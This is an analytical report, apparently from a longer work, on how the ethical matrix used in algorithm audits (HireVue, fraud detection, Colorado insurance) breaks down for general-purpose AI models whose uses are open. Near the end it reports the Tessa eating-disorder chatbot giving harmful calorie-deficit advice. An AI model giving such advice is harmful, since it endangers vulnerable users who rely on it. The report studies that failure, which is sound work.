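# Why listing stakeholders breaks down for general-purpose AI models

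## The ethical matrix and the single system it was built for

An ethical matrix is a table for working out whom a technology could harm or help. Each row is a party the technology affects, each column is a value or concern, and each cell describes how that concern applies to that party. The bioethicist Ben Mepham devised it in the 1990s for questions in farming and food, such as whether dairy farmers should inject their cows with a hormone that raises milk yields. In 2020 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and the philosopher Hanna Gunn adapted it to algorithms, and O'Neil's auditing firm now uses it to examine software that makes or influences decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The matrix is one kind of impact assessment, a structured record of a system's likely effects on people that an organisation usually writes before deploying the system.

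Filling in the table begins with stakeholder enumeration, in which somebody lists the affected parties before anybody judges how the system treats them. For a hiring test, the parties are fairly obvious: the applicants, the employer and the company that sells the test. They are not obvious for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which its maker releases without one fixed use. Whether this makes the method inconvenient or unusable depends on what each of its steps requires.

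### Mepham's table for food and farming

Mepham introduced the matrix in 1994, at the University of Nottingham's Centre for Applied Bioethics. He adapted its principles from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out four for doctors and nurses: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (doing no harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. As Schroeder and Palmer recount in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'* (2003), Mepham kept autonomy and justice and replaced the other two with a single principle of wellbeing.

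In the *Ethical Matrix Manual* (2006), the practical guide to the table, Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues relabel justice as fairness and tie each principle to a tradition in moral philosophy. Wellbeing represents utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the most good overall. Autonomy represents Kant's demand that one treat people as ends in themselves, and fairness represents John Rawls's theory of justice. All three are prima facie principles, meaning each holds unless a stronger consideration outweighs it in the case at hand. *Ethical Matrix* (2019), a shorter guide from the Food Ethics Council, to which Mepham belonged, explains that this arrangement lets people who disagree about theory work on the same table, because hardly anybody lives as a strict utilitarian or a strict Kantian and few people would reject any of the three principles.

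The principles form the columns. The rows are "interest groups", and Mepham and colleagues set two conditions for a row. The group must have ethical standing, meaning that it counts in its own right and not only as a means to someone else's ends. The technology must also affect the group in a systematically different way from the other groups. Every farmer also buys food, for example, but a new farming technique affects people differently as farmers than as shoppers. The groups need not be human. The four in Mepham's *Role of food ethics in food policy* are consumers, producers, treated organisms and the biota (the surrounding plants and animals). People dispute whether plants or ecosystems have ethical standing, but the Food Ethics Council recommends giving them a row if some part of society holds that they do.

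The matrix has only four rows because each row adds three cells and the participants have to talk through every cell, so six rows already mean eighteen discussions. But the limit is not strict. When Matthias Kaiser and Ellen Marie Forsberg ran a workshop on the future of Norwegian fishing, the matrix grew to seven rows after discussions with fishermen, consumers and others, and one of the new rows was for future generations.

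The worked example in the manual concerns bovine somatotrophin (bST), the milk-raising hormone. This is its table, slightly shortened:

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers | Satisfactory income and working conditions | Freedom to manage the farm | Fair trade laws and practices |
| Consumers | Safe food, quality of life | Informed, democratic choice | Affordable food |
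| Dairy cows | Animal welfare | Freedom to behave naturally | Intrinsic value |
| Biota | Conservation | Biodiversity | Sustainability |

At this stage each cell contains a criterion for respecting that principle for that group. The participants then add evidence on whether the technology meets the criterion better or worse than the status quo. For the wellbeing of cows, the evidence includes a product label that lists 21 possible side effects, and the manufacturers' reply that vets can treat the resulting diseases. For the wellbeing of farmers, it includes an average yield increase of 12 to 15 per cent, and economic data suggesting that some farmers lose money by using the hormone. For the autonomy of consumers, it includes the fact that most American milk carried no label, so shoppers could not choose.

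Some users score each cell from −2 (the technology strongly infringes the principle) to +2 (it strongly respects it). Mepham and colleagues call adding up these scores a serious misuse, because the numbers are rough and the cells are not equally important. A duty not to harm a cow, for example, may count for more than a duty to improve its life. The table therefore never yields a verdict, as the history of bST illustrates. The United States licensed the hormone in 1994, while the European Union extended its moratorium indefinitely in 1999. Mepham and colleagues attribute the difference to the importance each government attached to the same evidence.

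Even here, the rows depend on an earlier decision about scope. In the manual's protocol, the organisers define the technology under discussion before they define the interest groups. The cells are then filled with details of a single hormone, crop or fishery, even though Mepham's four generic groups seem applicable to any technology. That apparent generality has made the groups a candidate remedy for general-purpose models.

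### From principles to people's own concerns

O'Neil and Gunn published their adaptation as "Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix", a chapter in S. Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) complains that the collection's part on near-term questions has no paper on privacy, bias or fairness. He says that O'Neil and Gunn come close, but describes their chapter as mainly an argument for a methodological tool. That description is reasonable, since the chapter's lasting contribution was a procedure.

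O'Neil summarised the tool in a post for Dataiku, a data-software company. The rows are the stakeholders of one algorithm in what she calls a "given fixed algorithm context". The columns are the concerns that stakeholders state when asked what it would mean for the algorithm to succeed or fail, and these replace wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. If people within a group have different concerns, each subgroup gets its own row. In a table for a hiring algorithm, older applicants, veterans and applicants with disabilities are therefore listed separately from applicants in general. O'Neil does not claim that the result is objective, since different stakeholders would lead the conversation differently. She describes the table as a way to make sure that nobody has overlooked an obvious problem.

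This change makes the list of rows much more important. If Mepham's workshop forgets a group, the table lacks one row but still has the three principles as its columns. In O'Neil and Gunn's version, the columns come from conversations with the people in the rows. If the auditor forgets a group, nobody interviews it, so the table lacks both that group's row and a column for any concern that only that group has.

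### How ORCAA runs an audit

O'Neil founded O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) in 2016. The firm's auditors describe their procedure in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) shows the procedure applied to a product of HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates.

The auditors first define the use case, meaning who uses the system, on or for whom, and for what purpose. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use case, one that would raise hard questions about fairness. The audit covered the ready-made assessments that employers give to early-career candidates, including students on college campuses. A candidate answers interview questions on a webcam and plays psychometric games. Algorithms then score the performance on eight competencies, such as problem solving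 and adaptability. The employer ranks the candidates by score, invites the top ones to an in-person interview, rejects the bottom ones and has a human reviewer look at the rest. ORCAA excluded HireVue's custom assessments, which predict an outcome the client chooses, such as sales figures.

The next step is to list the stakeholders, meaning everyone who affects the system or is affected by it, including people who never use it. In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan give the example of software that grades essays in an English class. The vendor that wrote the software is the developer. The school that uses it to grade its pupils' essays is the deployer. The teachers who read the grades are users. The pupils' parents are affected third parties, because the software can harm or help them even though they don't build, deploy or use it. Brown and colleagues also list the pupils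 and the body that regulates schools.

ORCAA splits a group when its members have distinct concerns. If people with lighter and darker skin have different concerns about a facial-recognition system, each group gets its own row. Brown and colleagues also insist on this, and add that an auditor needs to know the setting to see where to split. The grading software might treat pupils of colour differently from other pupils, and whether that is a real concern depends on facts about the school and the surrounding society that an auditor can't find in the code.

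With the rows in place, the auditors interview representatives of each group. They describe the system in plain terms and ask how it could fail or benefit that group. The answers become the columns. In the HireVue audit, ORCAA spoke to the company's own data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. Outside the company, it spoke to a client, a researcher on AI fairness, Integrate Advisors on behalf of neuro-atypical candidates, and two organisations, Jopwell and re:work, on behalf of minority candidates. ORCAA's list of interviewees mentions no individual job-seeker. This is probably unavoidable in an audit that took about two months, but it means the method relies on representative organisations existing and being easy to identify.

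The auditors then rate each cell. They consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how severe it would be, using existing data where they can get it. They also check for hard constraints, such as a law against discrimination. They colour a cell red if a stakeholder could suffer grave harm or if the algorithm breaks a hard constraint, yellow if the cell raises some ethical worry, and green if the system meets the stakeholder's objectives and raises no ethical worry. No formula combines likelihood, numbers and severity into a colour. Like Mepham's scores, the colours do not add up to a total, so green cells do not offset a red one.

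The auditors then look at the whole table and weigh the rows against each other. In practice, this usually means asking which kinds of mistakes the system makes and whom each kind harms. With HireVue, they mainly discussed which concerns would be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder or might stop the algorithm from working at all.

The last step turns the worst cells into something measurable. O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a forum at the US Senate, compares this to designing an aeroplane's cockpit. Each major type of failure gets a dial with a redline, a value beyond which somebody has to act. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California State Assembly's website, similarly ends the matrix procedure with statistical tests and remedial steps for the key risks.

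One of HireVue's dials is the adverse impact ratio, which divides the pass rate of the group that does worst by the pass rate of the group that does best. If 70 per cent of women and 75 per cent of men pass, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93. The redline is 0.8, from the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators apply to hiring. A ratio above 0.8 counts as reassuring only if the sample has at least 50 people in each group and 400 in total. HireVue also tests whether the difference is statistically significant, and it withholds an assessment if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is significant. The company had this test in place before ORCAA arrived, so the audit matched a stakeholder's fear to a number that HireVue was already monitoring.

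The audit also found a new problem in another cell of the matrix. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, began scoring them automatically, and reported that the gap had closed. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of these changes without verifying it independently, so the case is stronger evidence that the matrix can help find a problem than that HireVue fixed this one.

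ORCAA's auditors treat the matrix as a living document, which they would like to draft while the developer is still designing the system and revise afterwards. They admit that they can't always identify all the stakeholders at the start and that nobody can find a representative for every point of view. People who are indirectly affected may come forward later, or a subgroup may raise a new concern. The method can therefore work with an incomplete list, provided that the system's use doesn't change while the auditors correct it.

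### The fraud detector, cell by cell

The auditors' own teaching example in MIT Sloan Management Review is a payments company whose algorithm reviews every transaction and flags the ones that look most like fraud. When it flags a transaction, the company blocks the payment and freezes the customer's account. The simplified version has two parties and two ways of going wrong, and so four cells:

| | An honest payment gets flagged | A fraudulent payment gets through |
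|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | Major headache: blocked payment, frozen account | Indifferent |
| Payments company | Moderate worry: lost business, complaints | Harmed |

A false flag cuts off an honest customer's access to money. How often this happens depends on how readily the algorithm flags payments, and every honest customer is at risk because the algorithm reviews every payment. Gravity is harder to settle. ORCAA reserves red for grave harm or a broken constraint, so a frozen account probably rates yellow for somebody who can wait a day for a refund, but it could well be red for somebody whose rent is due that afternoon. Under ORCAA's rule on subgroups, customers with no other account should then have a separate row.

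For the company, the same false flag costs some business and brings in complaints. The auditors call this a moderate worry, which fits yellow.

When a fraudulent payment gets through, the company loses money. The colour of its cell depends on how much, which the company can check in its own records. The auditors prefer existing data of this kind to guesswork. According to them, honest customers don't care about missed fraud, so their cell is closest to green.

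The cells conflict because flagging more payments catches more fraud but also freezes more honest accounts. For a given algorithm, no setting improves both columns, so somebody has to decide how many frozen accounts an intercepted fraud is worth. A company looking only at its own row would set the algorithm to suit its own losses. The matrix includes a row for customers so that the harm to them is considered too. Dials for the customers' cell could be the share of flagged payments that turn out to be honest and the time it takes to unfreeze an account, each with a redline agreed in advance.

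A full version of the matrix would need more rows. A customer whose card has been stolen is honest too, and cares when the thief's payment goes through, unless the company refunds the money promptly. A shopkeeper loses a sale when the buyer's payment fails, and may have no relationship with the payments company's algorithm. These parties are easy to think of because the example specifies exactly what the system does. It blocks payments and freezes accounts, so one can trace a blocked payment to the people at either end.

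### Colorado, where a statute supplied the rows

In one of ORCAA's cases, most of the stakeholders came from a statute. Colorado passed Senate Bill 21-169 in 2021 to protect consumers from unfair discrimination by insurers, particularly through algorithms, predictive models and large collections of data. ORCAA helped the state's Division of Insurance implement the law. The statute forbids discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression, and each group within those classes got a row in the matrix. The columns came from the stages at which an insurer can treat a customer unfairly, including marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims handling.

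The table was still very large, so the Division narrowed it. The law covers all lines of insurance, but the Division began with life insurance underwriting, which is the decision on whom to cover and at what price. Within underwriting, it looked first at race and ethnicity.

Much of the remaining work was deciding when two applicants are similar enough that a difference in their treatment needs explaining. ORCAA calls this part of an audit Explainable Fairness. It involves comparing outcomes between groups after allowing for factors that everyone accepts as legitimate, and debating openly which factors those are. For life insurance, the Division proposed the type of policy, the size of the death benefit, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. Under its draft regulation, insurers would have to regress approvals and prices on race with those factors held constant. For approvals, a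 gap would trigger further tests if it was statistically significant (p-value below 0.05) and larger than five percentage points. An insurer that failed those tests would have to correct the outcome.

The matrix is easiest to apply in the Colorado case. A legislature had already decided whose treatment matters, so the auditors did not have to make the hardest judgement, and their list had an authority that no consultant's list could have. But the list is limited to what the statute covers, and it classifies only people who apply for insurance. A widower left with nothing because an insurer wrongly refused to cover his wife is also harmed, but a list of protected characteristics would not put him in the table.

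### A fixed context, and models that come without one

ORCAA's auditors write in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* that their approach "relies on knowing the complete use case", and they conclude that each algorithm needs separate consideration in each use. O'Neil's Senate statement lists three steps to a matrix, the first of which is titled "Fix a Use Case". She therefore writes that "there is no universal checklist for the safety of all AI systems", though she thinks there is a reliable way to assess any given one. On the first page of the HireVue report, ORCAA likewise restricts its findings to the use that it examined. In August 2026 ORCAA was still offering its audit as an assessment of "a specific use case", for generative AI as well as other systems.

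*Auditing as Policy* (O'Neil, 2023), a memo for the OECD's competition committee, gives a good example of why the auditors hold to this. The example is a hypothetical score that predicts a person's risk of type 2 diabetes. Your doctor would use the score to help keep you well, but an employer can use it as a pretext for not hiring you. The code is the same in both cases, but the stakeholders and their concerns could be completely different.

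Brown and colleagues also make this assumption, though they work with a different audit instrument. They require a description of the context before stakeholders can be listed. They want to know who deploys the algorithm, for what stated purpose, how people act on its output and whether a human can intervene. They think that without those answers an auditor can't list all the stakeholders or choose sensibly what to measure.

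When an auditor examines a general-purpose AI model, most of those questions are still open. Take the models behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. People use ChatGPT to draft job applications, debug programs, and ask whether a rash needs a doctor. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, which build their own products on them. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. But if a property firm uses the same model to build a tool that screens tenants' applications, OpenAI is the developer, the firm is the deployer, and a tenant the tool rejects is an affected third party who may never learn that a model was involved. OpenAI could not have named the firm or the tenant when it trained the model.

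O'Neil concedes in the OECD memo that listing stakeholders and failures works "pretty well" for something as narrow as a hiring algorithm, but not so well for ChatGPT or Facebook's newsfeed. She writes that "those huge examples are not auditable, at least not comprehensively", and proposes auditing the most dangerous uses one at a time.

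## Which steps fail when the use is left open

An auditor working with the ethical matrix lists the parties, consults them, rates the cells and weighs the rows against each other. If O'Neil is right that nobody can audit ChatGPT comprehensively, at least one of these steps must fail. It matters which one, because more auditors would help if the list of parties is merely too long, but not if a cell has no rating until somebody names a use.

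This report's own notation helps show what depends on the use. For a use u, S(u) is the set of parties the system affects, C(u) is the set of their concerns, and r(s, c, u) is the colour of the cell where party s meets concern c. Together these make up the matrix for that use, M(u). When ORCAA audited HireVue's software, it fixed u at the start and didn't have to consider it again. A general-purpose model has a set of uses, U, that nobody can list in full when the developer releases the model, and each use has its own matrix.

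### Where each step needs a use

For the tool that screens tenants' applications, S(u) includes the property firm, the applicants and the people who would live with them. When somebody asks ChatGPT about a rash, S(u) includes that person, perhaps a child who has the rash, and perhaps a doctor. The two lists have almost nobody in common except the developer. The developer can still list "users" and "people affected by the output", but an auditor would then have to work out who those people are.

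Even with a perfect list of stakeholders, the developer would find it difficult to consult them. A tenants' association can tell auditors how software that scores rental applications might fail its members. But if the auditors describe a program that writes text in reply to text, the association has to guess that landlords will use it for scoring before it can raise those concerns. The guess may be a good one, but the developer can't tell which of the concerns it has collected are about uses that will actually occur.

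Rating harms is harder still, because their likelihood, reach and severity all vary with the use. A wrong answer about a rash does little harm if the cause is hot weather, but could be fatal if the cause is meningitis. How often either happens depends on who asks and whether they also see a doctor. Metrics depend on the use too. HireVue's adverse impact ratio is calculated from pass rates, which don't exist for a model until somebody uses it to pass and fail people.

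Weighing the rows is possible in a sense, because developers can't avoid it. Making a model more reluctant to answer medical questions protects people who would have trusted a wrong answer but lets down people who have no doctor to ask. The fraud detector involved a similar choice between frozen accounts and missed frauds, but the people on both sides appeared in one small table. A change to a general-purpose model affects parties in many matrices at once, most of which nobody has drawn up.

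### Three ways to merge the matrices

If each use has a matrix, perhaps the developer could merge them into one matrix for the model. The small example below has three uses and one concern, that the model gives a wrong answer. The colours are made up, and a dash means the use doesn't involve that party.

| | Screening tenants | Advising on a rash | Debugging a shop's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants for a flat | Red | – | – |
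| People with a rash | – | Red | – |
| The shop's customers | – | – | Yellow |

The simplest merger is the union, which gives a row to every party that appears in any S(u). Three uses give three rows here. A few thousand uses would bring in anyone who rents, falls ill, shops, goes to school, applies for a job or receives a letter, which is nearly everyone. Most people would also appear several times, because ORCAA gives a separate row to each group with distinct concerns, and the same person has different concerns as a tenant and as a patient. Collapsing these rows into one called "everyone" wouldn't help, because a row in Mepham's matrix has to differ systematically from the others, and there would be no other group to compare it with.

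Another weakness of the union is that most of the merged table is empty, as the dashes show, because applicants for a flat have no stake in the shop's website. The filled cells are the original matrices placed corner to corner, and somebody still has to draw up each matrix.

An average would at least produce one colour per cell. Score green as 0, yellow as 1 and red as 2, ignoring for a moment that neither Mepham nor ORCAA would do arithmetic with such scores. The merged rating is then

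r_avg(s, c) = Σ p(u) × r(s, c, u),

where p(u) is the share of the model's use that u accounts for. If tenant screening is one use in a thousand and the dashes count as 0, the applicants' red cell averages out at 0.002, which is green. That is plainly wrong, since the applicants are no better off because other people are debugging websites.

Averaging only over the uses that involve tenants would be fairer. Suppose the property firm scores their applications (red) and tenants also get help with letters to their landlords (green). If nine in ten of these encounters are letters, the average is 0.2, close to green, but if nine in ten are screenings, it is 1.8, close to red. The model and the harms are the same in both cases, so the colour depends entirely on the probabilities, which nobody knows before release. Better forecasts would only partly fix this, because an average also lets many harmless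 letters offset a wrongful rejection. ORCAA's colours are meant to prevent such offsetting.

The worst case needs no probabilities. Each cell takes the worst colour that it has in any use:

r_max(s, c) = the maximum of r(s, c, u) over all u in U.

Under ORCAA's rules, one bad use is enough to make a cell red. Applicants for a flat are red because of the screening tool. Landlords turn red once somebody uses the model to forge references, and the shop's customers turn red once somebody uses it to write a convincing scam. Adding a use to U can make a cell worse but never better, so the table gets closer to solid red as the auditors think of more uses. ORCAA reserves its dials for the worst cells, and it can't tell which those are when almost every cell is red. The auditors could leave out far-fetched uses, but they would need at least rough probabilities to identify them.

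Merging the uses still works for the people who make the model, but not for those whom it affects only through its uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), a discussion paper on public participation in AI companies, describes the people who label training data as generally precarious and poorly paid workers. Their pay is the same whether the finished model screens tenants or debugs code. For a row like theirs, r(s, c, u) doesn't vary with u, so an average over the uses gives the same colour as the worst case.

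### Goodin and the people a decision might affect

Political philosophers have a version of this problem with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he immediately noticed that it had strange consequences. For example, a Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should be allowed to take part in American elections.

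Robert Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* explains why the all-affected principle is so hard to limit. People can't vote on who should have a vote, because they would need an electorate to hold that vote. The principle seems to solve this problem by defining the electorate without a vote, but Goodin argues that whom a decision affects often depends on what is decided.

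*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) gives the example of a choice between two options, one that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. If only the people actually affected may vote, A alone is entitled to vote if the first option wins, and B alone if the second wins. Nobody can then know who was entitled to vote until the vote is over. The natural fix is to include everyone either option could affect, so A and B both vote.

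This repair has no obvious stopping point. As Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument, a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else, so everybody in the world has a possible interest in every decision. Goodin also asks who should set the agenda. According to a reader's notes on the article, from the blog *Knowledge Should Be Free* (2021), he answers that in theory everybody should help to set it, because the decisions that might come onto it could affect anybody. Goodin accepts the result, writing that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...".

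"All possibly affected" is the same as the union over U, and it spreads for the same reason. Listing stakeholders is also circular in a similar way, because a developer decides whom to sell its model to and which requests the model should refuse, and these decisions change the set of uses. If OpenAI could reliably stop people from screening tenants with its models, rejected tenants would drop off its list. OpenAI would therefore need to know its stakeholders to decide which uses to block, but it couldn't list them until it had decided.

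The parallel is limited because a row in a matrix isn't a vote. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) separates who should make a decision from how they should make it, including whose interests they should consider. A rejected suitor, for example, has no right to a say in whom somebody marries, but the person choosing should be sensitive to the suitor's feelings. The matrix concerns how to decide. Goodin's conclusion is therefore much less alarming for auditors than for electoral officials, since it isn't absurd to try to consider everybody's interests. The difficulty for auditors is that considering people through the matrix means giving them a row, finding somebody to speak for them and rating their cells.

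Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out, leaving the decision to those with a real interest. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote on prejudice or on trivial or mistaken interests, so a large unaffected majority could outvote a small affected minority. In an audit, listing extra stakeholders does harm even if everybody is fair-minded, because each one takes up interviews and discussion time that could have gone to the worst-affected group.

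Lagerspetz's main objection is that people wanted a principle that draws boundaries, and one that includes everybody can't do that. It also doesn't follow from such a principle that we should include as many people as we can. If asking the whole world is a bad way to settle a local question, the same reasons may count against asking the whole country. Similarly, if auditors can't interview everybody a model might affect, a sample of the general public isn't automatically the next best choice. They may learn more from twenty tenants whom a particular tool has scored.

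Several philosophers have tried to narrow the principle. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, distinguish between interests that a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. Of these, "probably" seems a sensible middle course. Fung and Gray describe versions that count only important interests, or that give people influence in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, asks how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain people's interactions are, and refers to people a policy "significantly" affects.

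These are reasonable ways to shorten a list, but they all rely on information about severity or likelihood, which ORCAA's auditors get from the matrix only after they have listed the parties. Importance and depth are close to severity, and "probably" and "certain" express likelihood. For one fixed use, this order causes few problems, because the auditors can start with the obvious parties and correct the list as they go. For a model with open uses, they would have to rate the harms to decide whom to list, and they can't rate the harms without a specific use.

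The blog's notes mention two alternatives that Goodin considers: restricting what an electorate may decide to matters in which its members have a direct interest, and compensating outsiders for harm under international law. Similarly, a developer could forbid certain uses or compensate people after they are harmed. Unlike an ethical matrix, neither measure requires a complete list of parties in advance.

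### Thirty-eight students and a video chatbot

There is little experimental evidence for or against this argument. In the most relevant study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had students fill in impact assessments for the same AI model with and without a fixed use. The researchers expected the forms to work less well when the use was open.

The participants were 38 students with intermediate knowledge of machine learning, taking an AI ethics elective at an American research university. They worked on Zoom in teams of three or four during one 80-minute class in March 2023. In each team, one student played a machine-learning scientist, one played a product manager, and the other one or two represented people affected by the AI.

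Every team assessed an imagined model that powers a hyper-realistic video-chat agent. For half the teams, the company was adapting the agent to hold first-round job interviews. For the other half, users could describe any agent they liked and talk to it about anything. In the role descriptions for the interview version, the representative spoke for "potential job applicants". In those for the open version, Johnson and Heidari could be no more specific than "potential users", which leaves out people who don't use the agent but might be affected by it.

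Each team completed one of three forms. The US Chief Information Officers Council had published a test version of one for federal agencies. The Canadian Treasury Board's form is compulsory for federal bodies that automate decisions. It scores the answers and assigns the system one of four impact levels. Microsoft used the third form for its own products. That form is the closest to an ethical matrix because it includes a table with a row for each stakeholder and columns for possible benefits and harms.

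The students' worries depended on the use. When they had to choose the most urgent of seven values for their product, more students with the interview agent chose fairness, and many more with the open agent chose safety or human autonomy. Before they saw any form, both groups mentioned privacy, bias and accuracy. Only the interview group worried that candidates would cheat or feed the agent keywords. The open group worried about deepfakes, violent or explicit content, and people believing whatever the agent told them. These would be different columns in the matrix, although the underlying model is the same.

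Students with the open agent complained that parts of all three forms didn't seem to apply. This complaint was especially common about the Canadian form, which has a section on the system's end use. Johnson and Heidari cite five students who made it, out of the twelve who used that form in either version of the exercise. One thought the form was meant for someone who both develops a model and deploys it in a given field. Another said that, depending on the industry, there could be "all sorts of different issues" that the assessment would miss.

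But the forms did not simply fail. The students rated their own views from 1 to 5 before and after the exercise:

| Average rating, before → after | Job interviews (19 students) | Open use (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI | 4.11 → 4.26 | 3.89 → 4.37 |
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.21 → 4.05 | 4.00 → 3.84 |
| Responsibility of machine-learning experts | 4.26 → 4.63 | 4.21 → 4.37 |

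Concern rose more among the students with the open agent, although the forms suited their product less well. Some students also raised new issues afterwards, such as job losses, that nobody had listed as a priority at the start. The ideas often came from the form. All five students who named stereotyping as a top concern after the exercise had used Microsoft's form, which specifically mentions it. Several users of the American form became worried about children after answering a question about under-18s. A prompt can therefore work without a fixed use, though people tend to notice the issues it mentions.

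This evidence is modest. The participants were students with a one-paragraph product description, playing roles in organisations they knew nothing about. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their numbers suggestive. They also analysed the students' questionnaire answers, not the completed forms, so we can't tell from the study whether the open-use teams listed fewer parties or rated harms less accurately. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that people assessing the same model worried about different things once they knew its use, and that those who weren't given a use found that parts of the forms didn't fit.

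### Consulting people about a model with no set use

The students only imagined the people their product would affect. The best available evidence on what happens when companies try to consult the people affected comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three experts on public participation between spring 2022 and the following winter.

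The interviewees thought it much harder to involve the public when a system had no clear use. One practitioner doubted that participants could give useful feedback on a general-purpose technology, in contrast to a medical device, which has a "very specific intended use". Another found product work "really focusing" because the team could tell participants what the conversation was for and got clearer answers. This fits experience outside AI, where people deliberate best when they have a well-defined problem and plenty of background information.

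It is less clear how much to conclude from this, and the institute's own statements differ. In one place it says that public participation methods "are not well-suited for foundation models", another name for general-purpose models, but its executive summary says only that using them with these models needs further research. The interviews also reveal many other obstacles. Participation takes time and money, the staff who favour it often work far from the product teams, and managers want to ship products. The labs made little use of it even for products with an obvious purpose, so the lack of a specified use can't be the whole explanation. The evidence also consists of practitioners' opinions, mostly from before companies had much experience with public chatbots, rather than trials comparing consultations with and without a specified use.

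In the interviews, the practitioner who raised the medical device worried that the people labs invited would have nothing definite to respond to, not that labs would have nobody to invite. A longer list of stakeholders would not give those people anything more definite to respond to.

### Every matrix is incomplete

A defender of the matrix can reply that it is being judged by a standard of completeness that no matrix meets. Even the fraud detector's matrix needed more rows, and ORCAA calls the matrix a living document. An incomplete table can still reveal an obvious problem, which is all O'Neil claims for it.

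Johnson and Heidari's study partly supports this reply. They conclude that existing forms are incomplete in general, and they don't attribute this only to general-purpose models. For example, a student who used the Canadian form complained that no question had prompted the team to think about accessibility or about which subgroups might suffer most. But the forms did change what students thought about, including students who had the open agent. If a rough list helps a developer notice one serious harm before release, that justifies spending an afternoon on it.

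Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle that suits this defence. They suggest treating it as a tripwire, so that there is reason to investigate whenever a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. Auditors could maintain a matrix for a general-purpose model the same way, adding a row whenever they learn that another group is being harmed, so they wouldn't need to foresee everyone affected. But the harm would have to happen first, and someone would have to connect it to the model. A tenant who never learns that a model scored her application, for example, won't ask for a row.

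For the list of parties, a hiring test and a general-purpose model seem to differ in degree rather than in kind. Narrow systems change uses too, as in O'Neil's example of a diabetes score that passes from doctors to employers. A chatbot changes use far more easily, since all it takes is a different request. Corrections therefore work better when the use is fixed. If a shopkeeper comes forward about the fraud detector, the auditors add a row, their other rows stand, and the list is closer to a fixed S(u). If somebody builds a tenant-screening tool on a general-purpose model, the auditors have a batch of new rows and columns to add while other firms are creating the next batch.

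Organisations usually write impact assessments before deployment, when the developer of a general-purpose model can list some of the rows but has very little to put in the cells. ORCAA didn't know at first that HireVue's software treated very short answers differently across ethnic groups, but the rates existed, and an analysis could find them. The chance that a general-purpose model will wrongly cause somebody to lose out on a flat depends partly on what a property firm will decide to build. Before release, there is no record to check, and testing the model alone would not settle the question. After release, rating the cells gradually becomes an ordinary forecasting problem as people settle into habits and firms build products. Once a firm has fixed a use, the auditors can rate the cells for that use in the normal way.

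## One matrix for each use

O'Neil's remedy for ChatGPT was to audit its most dangerous uses one at a time. In 2024, she, Jake Appel and Sam Tyner-Monroe argued for this approach more generally in MIT Sloan Management Review. They argue that language models are hard to audit because people put them to so many uses, not because the models are technically complex.

Taking one use at a time has several advantages. With the use fixed, the auditor can rate every cell again, and needs no theory of how the model works inside because the questions are all about what the system does to people. An auditor who knows of one dangerous use can assess it without first listing all the others, and the thousands of uses that nobody has thought of don't invalidate the result. The findings also go to somebody who can act on them, because the organisation that deploys a chatbot decides what it is for, whom it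 reaches and when to switch it off.

The best reason, though, is that the same words can be sensible in one use and dangerous in another. The auditors give the example of a chatbot called Tessa.

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, had run a staffed helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, and more and more of them were in crisis. NEDA said the helpline wasn't set up for this demand, closed it in May 2023 and laid off its five paid employees. Tessa, a chatbot that X2AI had built and customised for NEDA, was meant to replace them. The auditors describe it as powered by a large language model. NEDA took Tessa down the same month, after screenshots on Instagram showed it giving harmful diet advice, such as keeping to a "safe daily calorie deficit".

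A general assistant might reasonably give that advice to a healthy adult who wants to lose weight, so someone testing the model by itself would have had no reason to count it as a mistake. It is a mistake when the reader has anorexia, and many readers of NEDA's website would have an eating disorder of some kind.

The auditors' matrix has five rows. As they describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review, it looks roughly like this:

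| | Harmful advice | Lost trust in NEDA | Helpful advice | Lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors with eating disorders | Red | Yellow | Green | – |
| Other visitors who chat with Tessa | Yellow | Yellow | Green | – |
| NEDA | Yellow | Red | Green | Green |
| X2AI | Yellow | Yellow | Green | – |
| Psychologists and other practitioners | Yellow | Yellow | Green | – |

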